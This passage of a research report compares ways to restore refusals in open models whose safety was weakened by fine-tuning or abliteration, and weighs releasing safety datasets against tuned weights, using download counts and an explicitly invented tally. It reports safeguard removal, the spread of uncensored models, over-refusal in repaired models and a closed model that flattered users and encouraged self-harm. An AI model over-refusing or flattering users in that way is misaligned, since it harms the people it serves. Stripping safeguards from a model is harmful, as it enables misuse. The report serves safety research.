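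SafeGene repairs fine-tuned models with a reusable adapter, a small set of weight changes like those LoRA produces. Wang and colleagues (not the STAR-1 group) weaken the safety of a copy of the safe model, then train an adapter that makes the copy behave like the original again. They keep the adapter only in the layers that respond most to harmful requests. To repair a newly fine-tuned model, they add the adapter to its weights and adjust one number per layer to set the adapter's strength there.

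Across five models and four tasks, harmful compliance averaged 32.2 per cent before fine-tuning, 39.9 per cent after it and 28.4 per cent with the SafeGene adapter. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points in Llama-3-8B to 21.5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90 per cent. Making the adapter takes 3,000 safety examples, and it can be reused only on models with the same architecture. Adjusting it for each new model takes a few more examples, but skipping this step raised harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, so a developer could use the adapter with little or no adjustment.

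SafeGene appears much weaker than the other repairs, but this may be partly due to the judge used to score it. According to the main judge, SafeGene reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 42.9 to 32.5 per cent. On a sample of the same requests, a second judge counted 80 harmful responses out of 2,400 (3.3 per cent) before the repair and 11 (0.5 per cent) after it. Both judges recorded an improvement, but their figures for the unrepaired model differ widely. Wang and colleagues advise checking repaired models for over-refusal.

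### Retraining abliterated models

Halloran tried the simplest repair on three chat models and three reasoning models that had been abliterated. He trained them on 243,000 general instruction examples, without dedicated safety data or the original weights. Their success at jailbreaking other models fell by 37.5 per cent on average, and they did not become much less helpful or much more likely to make false statements.

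That reduction is useful, but it doesn't show that the models had learned to refuse again. An attack can fail because the attacking model refuses to help or because it lacks the skill. Harmful fine-tuning removed many refusals from Halloran's reasoning models but made them worse at jailbreaking on average. The reduction is also surprising, since training on general instruction data often weakens refusal in models that still have it.

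### Is repair as cheap as removal?

These are the requirements of the main repairs. The results come from different tests and judges, so they can't rank the methods.

| Repair | Safety data | Original model | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in STAR-1 examples | 50 examples | Needed, to restart training | 80.2 → 4.9 |
| DER, mathematics | 250 examples | Needed once, to record its outputs | 66.0 → 0.5 |
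| LwF, mathematics | None | Needed throughout training | 66.0 → 2.7 |
| One example, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 example | Needed only to search for the example | 95.5 → 0.0 |
| NeST | About 20,000 examples, half harmless | Needed to locate the neurons | 53.8 → 0.8 |
| SafeGene | 3,000 examples, plus a few per model | Needed to make the adapter | 39.9 → 28.4 |
| Instruction training after abliteration | None | Not needed | Not comparable |

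For the first three methods, the higher figure comes from training without the protection.

Repair can look even easier than removal if we compare the number of training examples each needs. Training on one refusal undid the effect of 1,000 harmful examples, and both kinds of training take minutes. If either side could always reverse the other's work this easily, fragile safety training might not matter much.

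Removing and restoring safety are not symmetric, because the people who do each control different copies of the model. Zhang and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues designed their methods for companies that fine-tune models for customers and can repair every model before anyone uses it. Behrouzi and colleagues also assume that the developer hosts the model, and they exclude attackers who can change its weights. With an open-weight model, someone who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to restore them, and a repaired release does not change the copies that people already have. Repair therefore helps developers who lose safety by accident, but only if they notice the loss.

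Even a willing developer may have to repeat the repair. In Guo and colleagues' chat models, extra safety training brought harmful compliance to zero, but full training on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo it. Zhang and colleagues did not train their repaired models further, so their results don't show how long a one-example repair lasts. At 0.02 GPU hours per repair, repeating it every week for a year would take about one GPU hour. Testing the model after every update would take more effort, but without those tests the developer wouldn't know whether the repair had worked.

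Repair also has a harder goal than removal. Removal succeeds if the model complies with everything and stays capable, but a repaired model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests isn't enough to show that it does. DER's models, for example, were among the safest but refused up to 16 per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous.

For a reasoning model, the form of the refusal matters too. Zhang and colleagues print one harmful request with a Llama model's responses before the damage and after the repair. The original refusal included an explanation that the act was illegal and dangerous. The repaired model's refusal was an apology and an instruction to follow safety guidelines, closely echoing its single training example. A stock refusal like this may fade quickly in later training because it depends so little on the request. It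 also contains no reasoning. The DirectRefusal experiment showed that training a reasoning model on a thousand immediate refusals can badly damage its reasoning. One example would probably do less harm, but it can't teach a model to examine a request in its trace. Yong and Bach's 50 examples include safety reasoning, so their approach is the better-supported choice for a developer who still has the original training data.

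## Is it more useful to release safety datasets or safety-tuned weights?

Safety-tuned weights are more useful to people who run a model unchanged or compress it, while a safety dataset is more useful to people who train one. Few people seem to download either, so adoption matters more than the form of the release. No study appears to have compared the two directly. The download records below cover safety-tuned reasoning models, but the rest of the comparison is inferred from experiments on individual modifications, mostly to chat models.

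### What happens to open models after release

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) in Transformer. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) puts abliterated models alone at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

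Other counts are higher because they come from wider searches. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 download pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these offered an original model with its safeguards removed. Another 8,164 offered compressed copies of such models, 547 blends with other models, and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the pages and nobody checked its work against human labels.

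A label also doesn't show how a model behaves. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey of 8,608 modified models, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which found that they complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. The survey also found that more than half of the models came in a format designed for home computers, although people downloaded the uncompressed versions most.

The people who remove safeguards and the people who spread the results are mostly different. According to 10a Labs, only 24 per cent of the accounts that produced original models also repackaged models, and three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs argues that such removals hardly reduce the supply because other people's copies remain, though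 it doesn't report how many of those 936 models are still available elsewhere.

Some users don't need to download a model to use it without refusals. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model with its refusals removed and charges customers by the amount of text they process. Other accounts then repackaged that model 73 times. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Michigan Public quotes security specialists who see legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

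Hugging Face's rules depend largely on what a model is for. The copy of the rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", which doesn't obviously cover a general-purpose model that simply no longer refuses harmful requests. ConductAtlas also describes a duty on uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. That duty could arguably apply to a model that answers every request.

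Hugging Face seems to enforce its rules unevenly. In October 2026, it removed a model whose creator had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found other models by the same creator still available, and the company didn't respond to questions about the difference. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that 16.52 per cent of the models it found carried a "not for all audiences" label, and treats this as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged them for breaking its rules. But Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the label as a way to warn visitors about violent and sexual content, so the figure is weak evidence about enforcement.

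Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but thinks offering the modified models to everyone creates an extra risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to establish abliteration, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". A counter-terrorism commentary published in July 2026 supports open models but recommends that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and publish the results. It also recommends that hosting sites and companies that run models for customers share the responsibility. In the commentary's tests, two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of terrorism-related requests.

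Anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can therefore find one easily, no matter what safety data or weights developers release. The benefits of a safety release go to people who are content to have a safe model, or would be if it had no drawbacks for them.

### Few people download the safe versions

STAR-1 offers the best comparison because Wang and colleagues released both their data and the five models they had trained, along with their code. The table gives monthly downloads from Hugging Face. The STAR-1 figures come from Wang and colleagues' download page, the figure for the original model from a third-party listing, DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, and the last figure from a copy of the page for *RealSafe-R1-7B*.

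| Release | Downloads in a month | Recorded in |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1-7B, original | 304,400 | July 2026 |
| STAR-1 weights, 7B | 167 | July 2026 |
| STAR-1 weights, all five sizes | 399 | July 2026 |
| STAR-1 dataset, 1,000 examples | 132 | July 2026 |
| STAR-1's 915 harmless examples | 15 | July 2026 |
| RealSafe-R1 weights, 7B | 349 | August 2026 |

The original 7-billion-weight model had about 1,800 times as many downloads as the STAR-1 version. These counts are noisy because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, including automated ones, so a single testing program can generate many downloads. An earlier snapshot of the *DeepSeek-R1* download page gave 1.31 million for the original model, more than four times the July figure. The STAR-1 dataset had 243 downloads in late August, nearly twice as many as a month earlier, according to the page for *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B*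 from UCSC-VLAA, the account under which Wang and colleagues publish. These fluctuations are far smaller than the 1,800-to-one gap.

Download counts can't show whether the dataset or the weights did more good. One person may download the dataset once and use it to train a model that thousands of people run, while another may download the tuned weights, try them for an afternoon and delete them.

People download other safety datasets, so a general lack of interest doesn't fully explain STAR-1's low numbers. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows 39,100 monthly downloads for Anthropic's hh-rlhf, an older and much larger collection of human preferences between responses, and 7,760 for a content-safety dataset from NVIDIA. STAR-1 may have a smaller audience because it is specialised for reasoning models, or fewer people may have heard of it.

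The download figure for the harmless examples is more worrying. Wang and colleagues made them to reduce over-refusal, but people downloaded them only about a ninth as often as the main dataset. Most people who train on STAR-1 therefore probably use no harmless examples, unless they add some from elsewhere.

### What each release offers five kinds of user

Someone who runs a model unchanged needs the tuned weights, because a dataset doesn't help people who never train models. They can switch to the tuned weights by changing a file name, with no training or expertise. The main drawback is over-refusal, since a user who gets a few needless refusals can switch back to the original model just as easily.

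Safety-tuned weights are also more useful to someone who quantizes a model. Most of the safety should survive at 8 bits, though each 4-bit copy needs its own test. If that test showed a loss, only a dataset would help, because repairing the copy takes prompts and training. Few people who compress models are likely to make that repair. Someone who repackages hundreds of models can hardly retrain each one, but can repackage a safe model as easily as an unsafe one.

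For someone who fine-tunes a model on a new task, a safety dataset is more useful. Harmless fine-tuning can undo most of a model's safety training, so starting from safety-tuned weights offers uncertain protection. When Yong and Bach trained a chat model to reason, mixing in 50 examples from the STAR-1 safety dataset kept its compliance with harmful requests low. Safety-tuned weights still help because some methods for preserving safety during training compare the model with a safe version of itself.

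A developer training a new reasoning model can rarely use another model's safety-tuned weights directly, because the new model may have a different size or architecture. The safety-tuned model could generate training examples, but the developer would still need prompts. A safety dataset provides those prompts, and the developer can keep its reasoning traces or have another model write new ones.

Neither release stops someone who wants a model without the safety tuning, because they can still download the original distilled R1 models, which comply with many harmful requests. Making a safety-tuned version tamper-resistant therefore adds little protection while the original remains available. Tamper resistance would help more if the original developer built it into the only version it released.

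### A tally of 1,000 downstream models

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which of these users determine the answer. Suppose people make 1,000 downstream models from an open reasoning model that has had almost no safety training. The safety-tuned weights stay safe in every unchanged copy, 90 per cent of quantized copies and 40 per cent of fine-tuned ones. Adding the safety dataset during training makes 90 per cent of the resulting models safe. Suppose also, for now, that everyone who could benefit from a release uses it, except those who want safety removed.

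| User | Models | Safe with tuned weights | Safe with dataset | Safe with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model unchanged | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Quantizes it | 300 | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| Fine-tunes it for a task | 200 | 80 | 180 | 180 |
| Trains a new reasoning model | 50 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Removes safety | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 225 | 895 |

Releasing the weights is much more useful here, because 700 of the 1,000 models involve no further training. How well safety survives fine-tuning has little effect on this ranking. Even if fine-tuning always destroyed safety, the weights would still produce 670 safe models.

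The mix of users matters more. If 600 people fine-tuned the model, 150 trained a new one, 100 ran it unchanged, 100 quantized it and 50 removed its safety training, the tuned weights would produce 430 safe models (100 unchanged, 90 quantized and 240 fine-tuned) and the dataset would produce 675 (540 fine-tuned and 135 newly trained). Nobody knows the real mix, because Hugging Face can count uploaded modified models but not the copies that people run or alter privately.

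The assumption that everyone uses the release is the least realistic. Let w be the share of users who choose the tuned weights over the original, and d the share of people training a model who add the dataset. With the shares in the table, the releases produce

750w and 225d

safe models, so the weights do better only if w is more than 0.3 times d. If one user in ten chose the tuned weights, 75 models would be safe. If four in ten of those who train a model used the dataset, 90 would be.

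The download figures suggest that w is far lower than one in ten. The STAR-1 version of the 7-billion-weight model had 167 downloads and the original had 304,400, which would make w about 0.0005. The tuned weights would then make fewer than one model in 1,000 safe. Downloads are a poor measure of users, but even if this estimate of w were a hundred times too low, the tuned weights would make only about 41 in 1,000 safe.

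A dataset can avoid this problem, because the developer of the original model can train on it before release. Every downstream user then starts from safe weights without having to choose them. In the example, this would produce 750 safe models, the same number as if everyone adopted the tuned weights. Even a 1 per cent chance that the developer does this would produce 7.5 safe models on average, many more than the tuned weights produce at their apparent rate of adoption.

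That estimate attributes the whole benefit to the dataset, which is correct only if the developer would otherwise have done no effective safety training. DeepSeek's description of its small distilled models shows that such cases exist. But a large developer may prefer to write its own safety data, and the documented reuse of SafeChain and STAR-1 is by research groups. The conclusion depends on how likely an original developer is to use a public dataset, and there is little evidence about that.

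### Testing a model and inspecting its data

Published weights let everyone test the same model. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested the same RealSafe-R1-7B that other people download. Training on a published dataset can produce models that differ in safety. Two groups trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1's data and got very different safety scores, probably in large part because one group used LoRA. Someone who trains on a safety dataset therefore has to test the resulting model rather than rely on the scores reported by the dataset's developers.

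But weights reveal little about why a model behaves as it does. Anyone can open the STAR-1 dataset, see that it contains no harmless prompts, and expect over-refusal before training a model on it. They can also add harmless prompts and retrain. Zhang and colleagues released RealSafe-R1's weights without the 15,000 examples used for its safety training, so outsiders can measure the model's over-refusal but can't edit the data that caused it.

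Other researchers have already used published safety data. Lee and colleagues built ThinkSafe from SafeChain's prompts, and Huang and colleagues used SafeChain to measure how much safety training reduces reasoning ability. Casper and colleagues argue that a science of managing the risks of open-weight models needs open research, evaluations and reporting as well as open weights. They don't compare safety datasets with tuned models, but their argument counts against releasing weights alone.

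Mistakes are also harder to correct in weights. Casper and colleagues contrast open releases with OpenAI's April 2025 update to one of its closed chat models. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The developer of an open model can publish a correction but can't make people replace the copies they already have. People keep old copies of datasets too, but a flawed dataset does no harm until someone trains on it.

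### Four objections to releasing datasets

A dataset written by one model may suit other models poorly. SafeChain, for example, lowered one model's reasoning accuracy and made another less safe. This is a good reason to be careful with traces but not to withhold prompts, because a developer can keep the prompts and have the model being trained write its own responses, as ThinkSafe does. A model with little safety behaviour to draw on may still need a teacher's traces.

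Datasets also go out of date. STAR-1's traces follow rules drawn from companies' published policies, and its files haven't changed since April 2025. A company may change its policy on medical advice, for example, or people may start to misuse models in ways that STAR-1's categories don't cover. Tuned weights become outdated in the same way and are harder to update. A developer who has the dataset can rewrite the affected examples and retrain, while one who has only the weights must create new data first. People may also stop using the base models that the weights were tuned from, but the prompts can be reused with newer models.

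The objection that most users will never apply a dataset is stronger. Users need suitable hardware, some knowledge of training and a way to test the result, and they have to care enough to make the effort. Well-meaning developers who don't know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals have no reason to look for safety data. Shorter instructions and ready-made training code would help those who are looking. Fine-tuning software could reach the rest by adding a small set of safety examples by default, though nobody appears to have tested how many developers would leave that default on.

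Finally, someone could misuse the harmful requests in a safety dataset, though the risk depends on the responses paired with them. Harmful fine-tuning needs examples of compliance, but STAR-1 pairs each request with a refusal. Its requests also came from existing collections, so publishing them together probably adds little risk. Attackers can already find published datasets for removing safeguards, which are easier to use than an adapted collection of refusals.

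Some safety datasets carry more risk than collections of refusals. Zhu and colleagues' 800 corrective traces start with partial compliance with a harmful request and then correct it, so their openings could contain usable details. A dataset that includes full harmful answers as examples of what to avoid is riskier still, because it supplies the harmful content that refusals leave out. A classifier or a human reviewer should check the traces as well as the final answers before release.

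### When to restrict access

Casper and colleagues describe a range of options between fully closed and fully open releases. In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first, watches for unexpected uses and can adjust its plans before a wider release. None of the technical reports they examined for the most downloaded open models of 2025 mentioned a staged release.

The main problem with the STAR-1 safety dataset is that hardly anyone uses it, and requiring an application form for access would probably reduce its use further. A researcher might fill in the form, but a developer who wants to add 50 examples to a training run might not bother. Access restrictions make sense only where they protect something an attacker would struggle to get elsewhere.

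The best compromise is probably to split the dataset. The group can publish prompts, refusals and safe traces openly, and restrict any harmful answers or traces with dangerous details to researchers who explain why they need them. In many cases it can drop the restricted part. ThinkSafe and STAR-1 train models to refuse without using any harmful answers as targets. For subjects such as biological weapons, where even a precise question may reveal something useful, the group could replace detailed prompts with more general ones. This might weaken the training on detailed requests, so the group would have to test the tuned model on a private set of them.

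A restriction should also involve checking users. Stokel-Walker found a model with its safeguards removed that users could download only after accepting its creator's conditions. Accepting conditions doesn't establish who someone is or what they intend to do.

### Releasing both, and what to add

In the invented example, releasing both the dataset and the weights made 895 of the 1,000 models safe, more than releasing either alone. Releasing both takes little extra work, because a group that has trained a safe model already has the data, and a group that has made a dataset normally trains a model to test it. Unless the data are dangerous or the group has no right to share them, it has little reason to withhold either.

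A third useful option is to release an adapter, the small file of weight changes that LoRA produces. Users who already have the original model can download the adapter instead of another full model and apply it without any training. They should also be able to add it to a version of the same model fine-tuned for another task. SafeGene does something similar, but its modest results suggest that an adapter is less reliable than training on safety data.

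Adapters have two other weaknesses. An adapter works only on the architecture it was trained on. And in Lee and colleagues' experiments, training the small models on STAR-1 with LoRA left them much less safe than full training did. A group that plans to publish an adapter should test the adapter itself rather than assume it matches the fully tuned model. It hardly matters that users can remove an adapter in seconds, because they can download the original model just as quickly.

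Developers could also release a separate safety filter. Casper and colleagues note that several developers of open models, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have released companion models that check requests or responses. Anyone can leave the filter out, so it doesn't stop misuse. For a well-meaning developer, however, it has an advantage over both tuned weights and a dataset, because quantizing or fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter's weights. The filter may still perform worse if the modified model starts writing in an unfamiliar style, and existing filters are known to struggle with long reasoning traces.

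Groups that release safety data should also release their training code and enough detail for others to repeat the result. This includes whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning, the exact version of the original model, the prompt format and the judge used in the safety tests.

Most safety fine-tunes are published without test results for modified versions. A group could quantize its model to 8 and 4 bits, fine-tune it on a few ordinary tasks and repeat its original tests of refusal, over-refusal and safe reasoning. This would take modest computing power for a model with 8 billion weights. The results could show developers, for example, that a model is safe to compress in one format but needs safety examples during further training. Tests of deliberate tampering would be useful too, but tests of ordinary modifications are more urgent because those modifications affect the people a safety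 release can help.

It would also help to know how many people use each release. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could in principle show how many public models descend from a safety-tuned one. Mapping all of Hugging Face would currently take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and blends of several models remain difficult to trace. It would be simpler to start by asking people who upload a modified model to state which version they began with and whether they added safety data.

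Releasing tuned weights through popular repackaging accounts may be the easiest way to get more people to use them. 10a Labs found that new programs using models without safeguards became more common as those models became easier to install, and that the number of models available mattered less. If safe models follow the same pattern, a version in a convenient format, listed beside the original, could reach far more people than another set of full-size files on a research group's page. This is a guess based on the behaviour of people who wanted fewer refusals, and users who are indifferent to safety may keep downloading the model they know best.
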